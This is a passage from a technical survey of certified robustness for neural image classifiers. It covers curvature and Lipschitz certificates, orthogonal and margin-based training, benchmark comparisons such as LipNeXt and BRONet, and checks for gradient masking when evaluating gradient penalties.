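Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow fully connected networks classify it poorly. Entesari and colleagues extend curvature certificates to convolutional and residual networks, using a rule for composed functions. Let h(x) = f(g(x)), and write L for the Lipschitz constant of a function and K for that of its Jacobian. In l2,

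$$K_h\le L_f\,K_g+K_f\,L_g^2$$

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of h is the Jacobian of f times that of g. As the input moves, the Jacobian of g changes at a rate of at most K_g, and f amplifies this change by at most L_f. The point at which the Jacobian of f is evaluated also moves, by at most L_g per unit of input, and the Jacobian of g multiplies the resulting change by up to L_g again. Applying this rule one layer at a time bounds the curvature of the whole network. If no layer can stretch its input, every L is at most one, so the layers' curvature bounds add up instead of growing with products of weight norms.

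The rule only requires the first derivative to change at a limited rate, so it covers ELU, even though ELU's second derivative is undefined at zero.

Entesari and colleagues also tighten the bounds by fixing one of the two points in the definition of the Lipschitz constant. The tanh function has a global Lipschitz constant of 1, its slope at zero, but its average slope between 2 and any other point is below 0.582. A certificate at x needs only the *anchored* constant at x, since every perturbation starts there.

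They train with a penalty on the curvature bound and compare the result with two earlier defences, CRM and SLL, on CIFAR-10. CRM uses Lipschitz bounds to enlarge certified radii during training, and SLL builds networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with certified accuracy at three l2 radii.

| Network | Training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
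|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, 0.7M parameters | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| 3 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected layer, 1M parameters | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |
| 6 fully connected layers, 4M parameters | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
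| | Curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |

The penalty raises certified accuracy in every case, most at the larger radii. But the networks have low clean accuracy. The first reaches 79.95% with ordinary training, 19 points more than with the penalty. The radii are also small. The largest, 0.42, is below the customary 0.5 and guarantees robustness to l-infinity perturbations of only about 2/255.

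At the smallest radius, 36/255, the certified accuracy is close to the true robust accuracy. A fully connected network with 56.19% clean accuracy had a certified accuracy of 47.16% and an accuracy under PGD of 48.46%. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, so the certified accuracy is at most 1.3 points below it.

Entesari and colleagues also derive an *attack certificate*, which proves that a fooling input exists within a stated distance. Moving against the gradient lowers the margin at an initial rate of G, and curvature can offset at most Kr²/2 of that decrease, so the margin must reach zero if G² is at least 2Km. The earlier example does not meet this condition, since G² is 1 and 2Km is 24, but if the margin were 0.05, a fooling input would have to exist within 0.061. On the same network, attack certificates proved that 645 of the 10,000 test images are vulnerable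 at 36/255, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.74%. PGD had already given a tighter upper limit, so the certificates removed the need to attack those images but did not narrow the range of possible robust accuracy.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on second-order certificates has made the bounds more precise on very small networks. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the actual Hessian at the input and bound how fast it can change. If λ is the largest eigenvalue at x and T the largest rate of change of the Hessian, a function can rise by at most

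$$Gr+\tfrac12\lambda r^2+\tfrac16Tr^3$$

within distance r, for positive λ. Suppose that the curvature at the image in the earlier example is 1, although it can reach 6 elsewhere, and that T = 12. The same argument then gives a radius of 0.77, up from 0.67. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the bounds of order zero, one and two and keep the tightest, so the combination is never worse than any one of them.

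They tested the method on a drone controller with 6 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and 3 outputs, about 1,400 parameters. To verify which states the drone can reach, they used a *branch-and-bound* procedure, which splits the input region into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, the second-order bound cut the number of boxes from 908,000 to 119,700 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, it still needed far fewer boxes, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds. The l-infinity version multiplies the curvature term by the number of inputs. That factor is 6 for the drone but would be 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the method's success on the controller is little evidence that it would work on image classifiers.

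*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives explicit gradient and curvature limits for a network that outputs a smoothed maximum of linear functions. The gradient norm is at most w everywhere, where w is the length of the longest weight row, and the curvature is at most w²/τ, where τ controls the smoothing. The paper combines these into the limit wr + w²r²/(2τ) on the change in output within distance r, which is looser than the limit wr that follows from the gradient bound alone. The curvature term helps only if the first term uses the gradient norm at the input instead of w, as in the certificates of Singla and Feizi and of Entesari and colleagues.

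Methods for bounding the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks have improved since Hein and Andriushchenko's paper. Entesari and Fazlyab's survey of related work lists 2020 work that computes these constants exactly with mixed-integer programs, and faster methods from 2021 and 2022 that propagate bounds through the network layer by layer. They describe local bounds as much less conservative than global ones but harder to compute.

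Certificates for large networks use global bounds instead. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters by designing architectures for which the global bound is tight. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, says their main attraction is that each certificate takes a single forward pass and no outside algorithm.

Class-pair gradients, the core of Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, remain useful with global bounds. With one l2 constant L for the whole vector of logits, the difference between two logits can change by up to √2·L per unit of distance. A separate constant for each pair of classes is never larger than that and can be much smaller. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses such pairwise constants in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks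 proofs about its own code, so the proof covers the program that issues the certificate as well as the mathematics behind it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses a remaining gap between theorems like Hein and Andriushchenko's, which assume exact real numbers, and computers, which round their results.

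## Global Lipschitz constraints compared with local penalties

A sensitivity penalty lowers the slope of a network at or near its training images. A *global Lipschitz constraint* limits the slope at every possible input, whether or not it resembles an image. The limit is a single number L, such that two inputs at l2 distance r always have logit vectors at most Lr apart. With a known L, a certificate takes one forward pass. If m is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up, no perturbation shorter than

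$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the prediction. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers the top logit and raises the runner-up by Lr/√2 each, closing the gap by √2·Lr.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* plots the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

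### The product of layer norms

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*), so practical methods use an upper bound. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor a and the next by at most b, together they stretch them by at most ab, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. For a linear layer the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and for ReLU it is 1.

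The product of the layer norms can be a very loose bound. For example, the linear layers diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2) each have norm 2, so the bound is 4. But their composition is diag(0.2, 0.2), which has norm 0.2, so the certified radius is twenty times too small. The bound is tight only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured this looseness in a small ordinary network for MNIST. The product bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they found anywhere, which was only 1.13 times the largest gradient near a typical image. The search may have missed steeper points, so 40 is probably an overestimate. Still, most of the looseness came from multiplying norms and little from using one constant for all images. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the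 median perturbation DeepFool needed to fool the network was 0.97.

### Keeping every layer from stretching distances

If no layer has a constant above 1, neither does the network. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, justify this goal with a bound on the robust loss. Cross-entropy changes by at most √2 per unit of distance between logit vectors, so

$$\text{robust loss}\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$$

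The gradient penalty has the same form, with the gradient norm at the image in place of √2·L. The Lipschitz version needs no Taylor expansion and holds at any ε, but its second term is usually much larger.

To keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, Cisse and colleagues follow every ordinary weight update with a second one,

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)\,W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W$$

which turns each singular value s into s + βs(1 − s²). Values above one shrink and values below one grow. With β = ½, this is a standard algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, and a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR, which moves a value of 2 only to 1.998, so their networks tend towards the constraint without a guarantee of meeting it. In residual layers, which add two branches and could double the constant, they take a weighted average instead.

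"Parseval Networks" tests robustness only against FGSM. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations about 1% as long as the image vector, its method raised accuracy from the ordinary network's 44.62% to 55.41%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 2%, accuracy rose only from 67.21% to 69.10%, while one-step adversarial training of the ordinary network gave 84.87%.

*Spectral normalization*, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. This fixes the bound at 1 but does not make it tight. In the example above, the normalized layers are diag(1, 0.05) and diag(0.05, 1), and their composition has norm 0.05, one twentieth of the bound. Implementations usually estimate the norm during training with a few steps of the power method, which approaches the true value from below. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that a certificate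 based on such an estimate can be too large, and recommends methods that approach from above.

The singular values of an orthogonal matrix are all 1, so it leaves every length unchanged. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound on the linear layers is exact. Most methods train unconstrained parameters and convert them into an orthogonal matrix in every forward pass. One conversion is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which in two dimensions gives a rotation for any θ. Convolutions are harder, and several methods apply the conversion to each frequency after a Fourier transform. Other layers, such as AOL, rescale the weights so that the norm is at most 1 without forcing orthogonality.

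*LipNeXt* avoids the conversion by moving the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices at each update. Its only spatial operation shifts some channels by one pixel. The paper justifies this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. The published proof skips a step. The theorem fails for images as small as the kernel but holds when the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel.

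### Training for a large margin

Limiting the layer norms does little if the margins shrink as well. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore build the certificate into the loss with *Lipschitz-margin training*, which adds √2·cL to every wrong logit before computing the cross-entropy, where c is the l2 radius the trainer wants to guarantee. If the correct class has a logit of 2 and a rival has 1.5, with L = 1 and c = 0.5, the rival's logit becomes 2.21, and the image counts as an error until training raises the margin or lowers L. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies L by ten too, so the image still counts as an error. Overconfidence can make a loss-gradient penalty almost vanish, but it doesn't help the network reach the margin this method requires.

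Computing the product bound L takes one power-method step per layer, which Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate adds about as much computation as one more image per batch. On MNIST, their training reduced the bound from about 40 times the largest gradient found to 1.42 times. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, larger than the median perturbation that had fooled the ordinary network.

They also trained wide residual networks on SVHN and attacked them with 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, without restarts. The table gives accuracy in percent at three l2 perturbation sizes.

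| Attack size | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Penalty on spectral norms | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

Parseval training and the spectral-norm penalty did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because neither method enlarges the margins, and because batch normalization can undo a limit on the weights by rescaling the activations. Their method includes batch normalization in the Lipschitz constant L, but its median certified radius on SVHN was only 0.029, far smaller than the attack perturbations that most images withstood.

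Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output class that means "not certified". If j is the top class and K_i bounds the slope of logit i, the extra logit is

$$z_\perp=\max_{i\ne j}\big\{z_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon\big\}$$

which is the highest value the strongest rival could reach relative to class j. With logits (3, 1, 0) and every K equal to 1, the extra logit is 2 at ε = 0.5, so class 1 wins and the prediction is certified. At ε = 1.58 the extra logit is 4.16 and wins. The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy training pushes the network to be both right and certifiable.

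Leino and colleagues report 63% certified accuracy on MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58 and say that this beats all earlier methods. Singla and Feizi had reported 69.79% at that radius for a two-layer network, though that figure covers only the runner-up class. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that the project behind the Dafny certifier described earlier found errors in Leino and colleagues' reference implementation. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at 1.58 for a model that attacks could fool within that radius.

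### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) accept that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, but argue that the methods then used to compute the Lipschitz constant have theoretical and practical limits.

The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a network with one hidden ReLU layer cannot represent it if training forces the product of the two layer norms down to 1. To represent |x|, the network's slope must jump from −1 to +1 at zero, and each neuron that switches there contributes at most the product of the absolute values of its input and output weights. These products must therefore add up to at least 2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the layer norms is also at least 2.

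Changing the architecture removes this obstacle. *GroupSort*, an activation that sorts small groups of values, produces |x| from layers of norm 1 by sorting x/√2 and −x/√2. The residual block x + 2·ReLU(−x) also produces |x|. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites proofs that norm-constrained GroupSort networks, and residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1, can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Both proofs cover only a single output, while a classifier has one output per class.

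Another objection is that a small Lipschitz constant makes the classifier too smooth to be accurate. Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that accuracy does not depend on the constant, and that the loss sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The first claim is easy to verify, because dividing all logits of a network with constant L by L gives a network with constant 1 and identical predictions.

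The loss matters because the constraint limits the size of the logits. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance of 1 apart. With L = 1, a network can give both a margin of at most 0.71, where the cross-entropy is 0.40. Training therefore keeps adjusting the network for images it already classifies correctly. Dividing the logits by a *temperature* of 0.1 before the softmax reduces the loss on such images to less than 0.001, so training concentrates on images near the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy. AOL, which was introduced with a temperature loss, fits this pattern on CIFAR-10. In a comparison of networks trained without generated images, it has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%, and the lowest clean accuracy, 71.6%.

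Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and smooth around the data, which seems to favour methods that limit the slope only there. But Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify every point of a finite set at radius ε, there is another classifier that certifies the same points with a global constant.

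In the two-class proof, certified points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would have both labels. Each input then gets the label of its nearest certified point, and its score is its signed distance to the resulting boundary. This score has Lipschitz constant 1, and its absolute value exceeds ε at every certified point.

The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists. Training may not find it, and it may not work on new images. The construction is a nearest-neighbour classifier in pixel space, where, as Khan and colleagues note, Euclidean distance is not meaningful for images. Tsuzuku and colleagues' trained network is better evidence. The global maximum of its gradient was only 1.02 times the local one, so training against the global constant can spread the slope almost evenly.

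### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, claims the best results for certificates of this kind. The table compares it with BRONet, a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions. Accuracies are in percent and radii are in l2. Both networks' CIFAR results and BRONet's ImageNet results used additional training images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
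|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | not reported | not reported |
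| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

A separate LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet, has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier, much smaller network. At 36/255, LipNeXt's claimed 3-point lead on ImageNet is over models other than the BRONet trained with generated images, which is only half a point behind.

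Generated images account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10. Without them, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These figures are not directly comparable with the best l-infinity robust accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which is about 74% at 8/255, because neither attack set contains the other. An l2 ball of radius 108/255 contains an l-infinity box of only about 2/255, and the corners of the 8/255 box lie about four times as far from the image as the ball's radius. However, the l2 attacker may change a single colour value by 108/255, far more than the 8/255 the l-infinity attacker is allowed. On ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, an l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees robustness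 to an l-infinity attack of only about 0.1/255. Accuracy under attack, unlike certified accuracy, can also overstate true robust accuracy. A fair comparison would run a strong l2 attack at the certified radius.

### Limits everywhere and limits near the data

A global constraint guarantees robustness around any correctly classified image with a large enough margin, including images the network never saw in training. It therefore prevents the steep slopes that penalties can leave at test images or, as in the penalized Swin Transformer, a short distance from the clean image.

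The global Lipschitz constraint also applies in parts of the input space that contain no images. In practice, clean accuracy suffers, though it would not if networks could represent every sufficiently smooth classifier and training could find the best one. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has 57.0% clean accuracy, compared with 77.78% for the Swin Transformer with a gradient penalty, which has no robustness certificate.

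A gradient penalty roughly doubles the training time of an existing network. Computing a global Lipschitz bound adds little, but certified training also needs computation to keep layers orthogonal and to train with the larger networks and datasets that make up for the constraint. After training, certification takes almost no computation, while testing a penalized network requires a long series of attacks.

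The constraint also restricts the choice of architecture. Standard attention, the core of transformers, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, and it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no transformer is known to have been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A gradient penalty needs only differentiability, so it can be used with attention.

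Khan and colleagues compromise by adding Gaussian noise to training images and penalizing a network when the distance between its outputs for the clean and noisy images exceeds L times the distance between the inputs. The penalty covers a neighbourhood of the data without restricting the rest of the input space. A network trained this way, with a classifier that compares each output with learned examples of every class, kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at an l-infinity size of 0.20, while the accuracy of unconstrained networks collapsed. But random noise seldom points in the steepest direction, so a network can satisfy the penalty on every sample and still exceed L elsewhere. Khan and colleagues therefore call the robustness empirical rather than certified.

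## Testing whether a penalty gives robustness or only small gradients

Training with a penalty doesn't certify that a network is robust, so researchers have to attack the network to find out how robust it is. A low penalty isn't enough evidence, because a network can lower its penalty without moving its decision boundary. Some ways of doing this also weaken gradient-based attacks, so the accuracy measured under those attacks is too high.

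### Three ways to lower a penalty and stay vulnerable

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single input value. Its margin, the correct logit minus the wrong one, is 5 at a training input and falls by 50 for each unit of distance the attacker moves the input, so the decision boundary is 0.1 away. The table compares this network with three altered versions.

| Network | Margin at the input | Slope of the margin there | Cross-entropy gradient | Distance to the boundary |
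|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 50 | 0.335 | 0.1 |
| All logits divided by 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.244 | 0.1 |
| All logits multiplied by 4 | 20 | 200 | 0.0000004 | 0.1 |
| Flat up to 0.05, then falling by 100 per unit | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Dividing the logits by 100 cuts the Jacobian by a factor of 100 and its squared norm by a factor of 10,000. In the training loss, only the clean cross-entropy gets worse, rising from 0.007 to 0.668. This rescaling doesn't hinder an attacker, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient.

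Multiplying the logits by 4 can divide the cross-entropy gradient by about 800,000, as in the logistic example with the enlarged weights. Ordinary networks are also overconfident enough on a few images to have tiny gradients. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on an undefended ResNet-50, the network still classified 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images correctly. The l1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack succeeded on every image, so PGD probably failed on those images because the gradient was too small to follow.

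The last network in the table has a ReLU neuron that switches on just beyond the input. The network's margin is 5 − 100·ReLU(δ − 0.05), where δ is the distance moved. Any penalty computed only at the input is zero, as is a finite difference with a step of 0.01, and an attack that starts at the input has no gradient to follow. If the attacker may move the input by up to 0.2 either way, a random starting point lands on the slope 37.5% of the time, and ten restarts find the boundary with 99% probability. In an image with thousands of coordinates, the steep region may fill a much smaller share of the region the attacker can reach, and restarts then help less.

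### Three conditions that together suffice

Finlay and Oberman derive bounds that explain what each of these networks lacks. Let ℓ₀ be a loss value below which the prediction is always correct. The loss gap is then ℓ₀ − ℓ(x). If the loss can never change faster than L per unit of distance, a fooling perturbation must have a size of at least

$$\frac{\ell_0-\ell(x)}{L}$$

A smaller slope alone does not improve this bound, because dividing the logits by 100 divides both L and the gap by 100, leaving their ratio unchanged.

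Like other global bounds, this one is usually loose. Their other bound uses the input gradient g at the image and the *first-order error* ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction within distance ε. The loss after a perturbation of size up to ε is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₊ + ω(ε), where ‖g‖₊ is the dual norm. No such perturbation can fool the network if

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_{+}+\omega(\epsilon)<\ell_0-\ell(x)$$

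A model is therefore robust at an image if the loss gap there is large and both the gradient and the first-order error are small. Finlay and Oberman define ω as the largest first-order error over all images, but the argument for one image needs only the error at that image.

For the loss, they use the largest wrong score minus the correct score. It is negative when the prediction is correct, so ℓ₀ is zero and, with logits as the scores, the gap equals the margin. For an attack of size 0.2, the four networks fail as follows:

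- The original has a gap of 5, but the gradient term is 0.2 × 50 = 10. Its gradient is too large.
- With the logits divided by 100, the gradient term is only 0.1, but the gap is 0.05. The gap is too small.
- The network that is flat at the input has a gap of 5 and no gradient, but its loss rises by 15 over a distance of 0.2. Its first-order error is too large.
- With the logits multiplied by 4, the gap is 20 and the gradient term is 40, so the gradient is too large.

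With cross-entropy loss, the last case fails for a different reason. With two classes, the prediction is correct whenever the cross-entropy is below log 2, so the gap is about 0.69. The gradient term is almost zero, but the loss at a distance of 0.2 is 20, and nearly all of that is first-order error. The same steep network failed under the previous loss because of its gradient. Attacks on logit differences work against overconfident networks because the gradient of that loss does not vanish.

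A real network can also have a small gradient on an image it misclassifies. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared gradient norms on the clean images that their Swin Transformers misclassified. The norms were concentrated at high values in the adversarially trained network, while the network trained with the gradient penalty had many more low ones. Where the norm is low, the penalty is small even though the prediction is wrong.

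### How far the bounds go in practice

Finlay and Oberman could not compute L or ω exactly for their networks, so they sampled both over batches of images and estimated each maximum by fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest samples. On CIFAR-10, the largest gradient norm they found was 122.34 for the ordinary network, 2.52 after PGD training at 8/255, and 1.33 with the strong squared l2 penalty.

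For the network with the strong l2 penalty, the first bound gave an average distance to the nearest fooling input of 0.30, and the bound with ω gave 0.50. Both are below 0.81, the average distance at which attacks found fooling inputs, as valid lower bounds would be. Under l-infinity attacks, however, the first bound was useless and the bound with ω was sometimes wrong. At 8/255, it put the error rate of the network with the strong l1 penalty at no more than 55.30%, but attacks reached 58.69%. Because L and ω are only estimates, these bounds are not certificates.

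They also tried *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise, takes the most common answer, and gives a certificate for this noise-averaged classifier. At an l2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 8% for the undefended network, 37% with the strong l2 penalty, and 57% for the best published smoothed model in their comparison. The method uses only predictions, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result. This is good evidence that the penalty did more than shrink gradients, although the certificate doesn't cover the network without the added noise.

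### Why researchers distrust small gradients

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the standard example of small gradients without robustness. The trainer divides all logits by a temperature before the softmax and drops the division after training. With the temperature of 50 that Ross and Doshi-Velez used, a logit margin of 5 during training becomes 250 at test time. Single-precision arithmetic then rounds the wrong class's probability of about e^(−250) to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero too.

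Ross and Doshi-Velez found that a distilled network seemed robust because its gradients were so small. On MNIST and notMNIST, the FGSM examples made against it were usually identical to the original images. The apparent robustness vanished when they used examples made against another network. The distilled network also failed against targeted FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. With a wrong label in the loss, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label is no longer close to zero, so the gradient returns to full size.

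Papernot and colleagues described the general problem, gradient masking, in 2017. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2018 against judging defences by weak attacks. Uesato also helped develop the curvature penalty CURE, which probably explains why its evaluation included a gradient-free attack.

In the same year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine ICLR 2018 defences. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The causes of masking included operations without a derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded.

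None of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined was a penalty on the input gradient, the Jacobian or the curvature. The closest was cascade adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and also pulls the logits of clean and attacked images together. They could not reduce its claimed accuracy, but that was only 16% at an l-infinity size of 0.015, where PGD adversarial training kept over 70%. The study covered only defences from one conference that claimed robustness to an attacker with the weights, so it left out Ross and Doshi-Velez's paper, which appeared at a different conference that year. The study is therefore not evidence for or against the sensitivity penalties.

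Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, was meant to make the network less linear, the opposite of what a linearity penalty does. It replaces each colour value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only, and accuracy fell to 30%. In their tests, adversarial training alone kept 47%.

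### Diagnostic checks

The problem was visible in the original results for thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made against a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack that used the defended network's own weights reduced it only to 80%. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, so accuracy should never be higher against the attacker who has them.

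Carlini, Athalye and colleagues collected checks of this kind in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several defences that others later broke, and they warn that following the list blindly does more harm than good. The checks that matter most for penalties are these:

- **More steps.** Accuracy should stop falling as the attack gets longer. A one-step attack that beats a multi-step attack means that the longer search is getting stuck.
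- **Gradient-free attacks.** These should do no better than attacks with gradients. If they do, the gradients are misleading.
- **Transfer attacks.** Adversarial examples made against another network should be weaker than examples made against the network itself.
- **Larger perturbations.** Accuracy should fall steadily as ε grows and reach zero, because an attacker without a limit can replace the whole image.
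- **Random search.** Trying 100,000 or more random points in the ball should not turn up adversarial examples where gradient attacks found none.

Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every case of masking. They also recommend an *adaptive attack*, which the evaluator designs after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. Such an attack could target logit differences if the network is overconfident, or start from many random points if the network is flat at the input.

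### Results for the main penalties

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their CURE-trained WideResNet at 8/255 with PGD of increasing length. Accuracy barely fell with more steps, from 41.4% after 20 to 41.1% after both 40 and 100. They also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss after adding a small random vector to the image with the loss after subtracting it. SPSA left accuracy at 44.5%, higher than PGD did, as expected if the gradients are useful to an attacker. On a sample of 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar logit differences, and SPSA did clearly better on only a few.

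These checks all concern how long the attack searches and where its gradient comes from. The stronger attack that Qin and colleagues later ran lowered the published CURE model's accuracy by only a few more points. The earlier evaluation had therefore somewhat overstated the model's robustness, but it had not missed a collapse in accuracy.

The accuracies that Finlay and Oberman report for the finite-difference penalty combine four attacks, so they are more reliable than accuracies under PGD alone. One of the four, the Boundary attack, uses no gradients. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but another attack did so for a significant share. Finlay and Oberman do not give the accuracy under each attack, so a reader cannot tell whether the Boundary attack ever revealed gradient masking.

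Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the most complete set of checks, on a Swin Transformer trained with an l1 gradient penalty. Besides the longer, additional and transferred attacks described earlier, they tried a version of PGD that follows the gradient instead of its signs, while keeping the l-infinity limit. As expected, this attack was weaker, leaving 65% accuracy compared with 54% for ordinary PGD with 100 steps. AutoAttack left the lowest accuracy of all the attacks.

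In their CIFAR-10 test, switching from PGD with 50 steps and five restarts to AutoAttack lowered the penalized network's accuracy by 7.1 points, from 46.66% to 39.60%, and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8 points. If the penalty had been masking gradients, the penalized network's accuracy should have fallen much further than the adversarially trained network's.

**Penalties that failed a check.** Accuracy with SOAR, the second-order penalty, was 20 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD, the clearest case of gradient masking among the penalties covered so far. Accuracy should also reach zero at large perturbations, but Hoffman and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept some accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, possibly because the attack was poorly tuned.

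### Early papers and weak attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (May 2017), Carlini and Wagner advised researchers not to rely on FGSM or JSMA alone, or to evaluate only on MNIST. They added that most of the papers they had examined followed none of their recommendations. Six months later, Ross and Doshi-Velez published their penalty, which they tested on three datasets but only under single-step attacks. A year after the advice, Jakubovitz and Giryes tested their Jacobian penalty without any attack as strong as PGD.

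Weak attacks and masked gradients are separate problems, and the results of Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest the first. Examples made against their penalized networks fooled all the other networks about equally well, which would be unlikely if those gradients carried no information. Yu and colleagues' test of a cross-entropy gradient penalty supports this, since multi-step attacks used the gradients to find adversarial examples that FGSM had missed.

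### DeepDefense

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) propose a penalty in *DeepDefense* that acts on the direction of the gradient. At each chosen layer, it raises the cosine between the layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. At the input, this pushes the gradient to point along the image. Lin and colleagues argue that a perturbation at right angles to the image then leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

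A penalty that uses the cosine to align the input gradient g with the image does not directly limit how much an attack can raise the loss, because the cosine ignores the gradient's length. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the FGSM step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ to first order, whatever the direction of g. For example, if the image is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, 3), they are perfectly aligned, but an attack of size 0.1 in the same direction still raises the loss by about 0.6.

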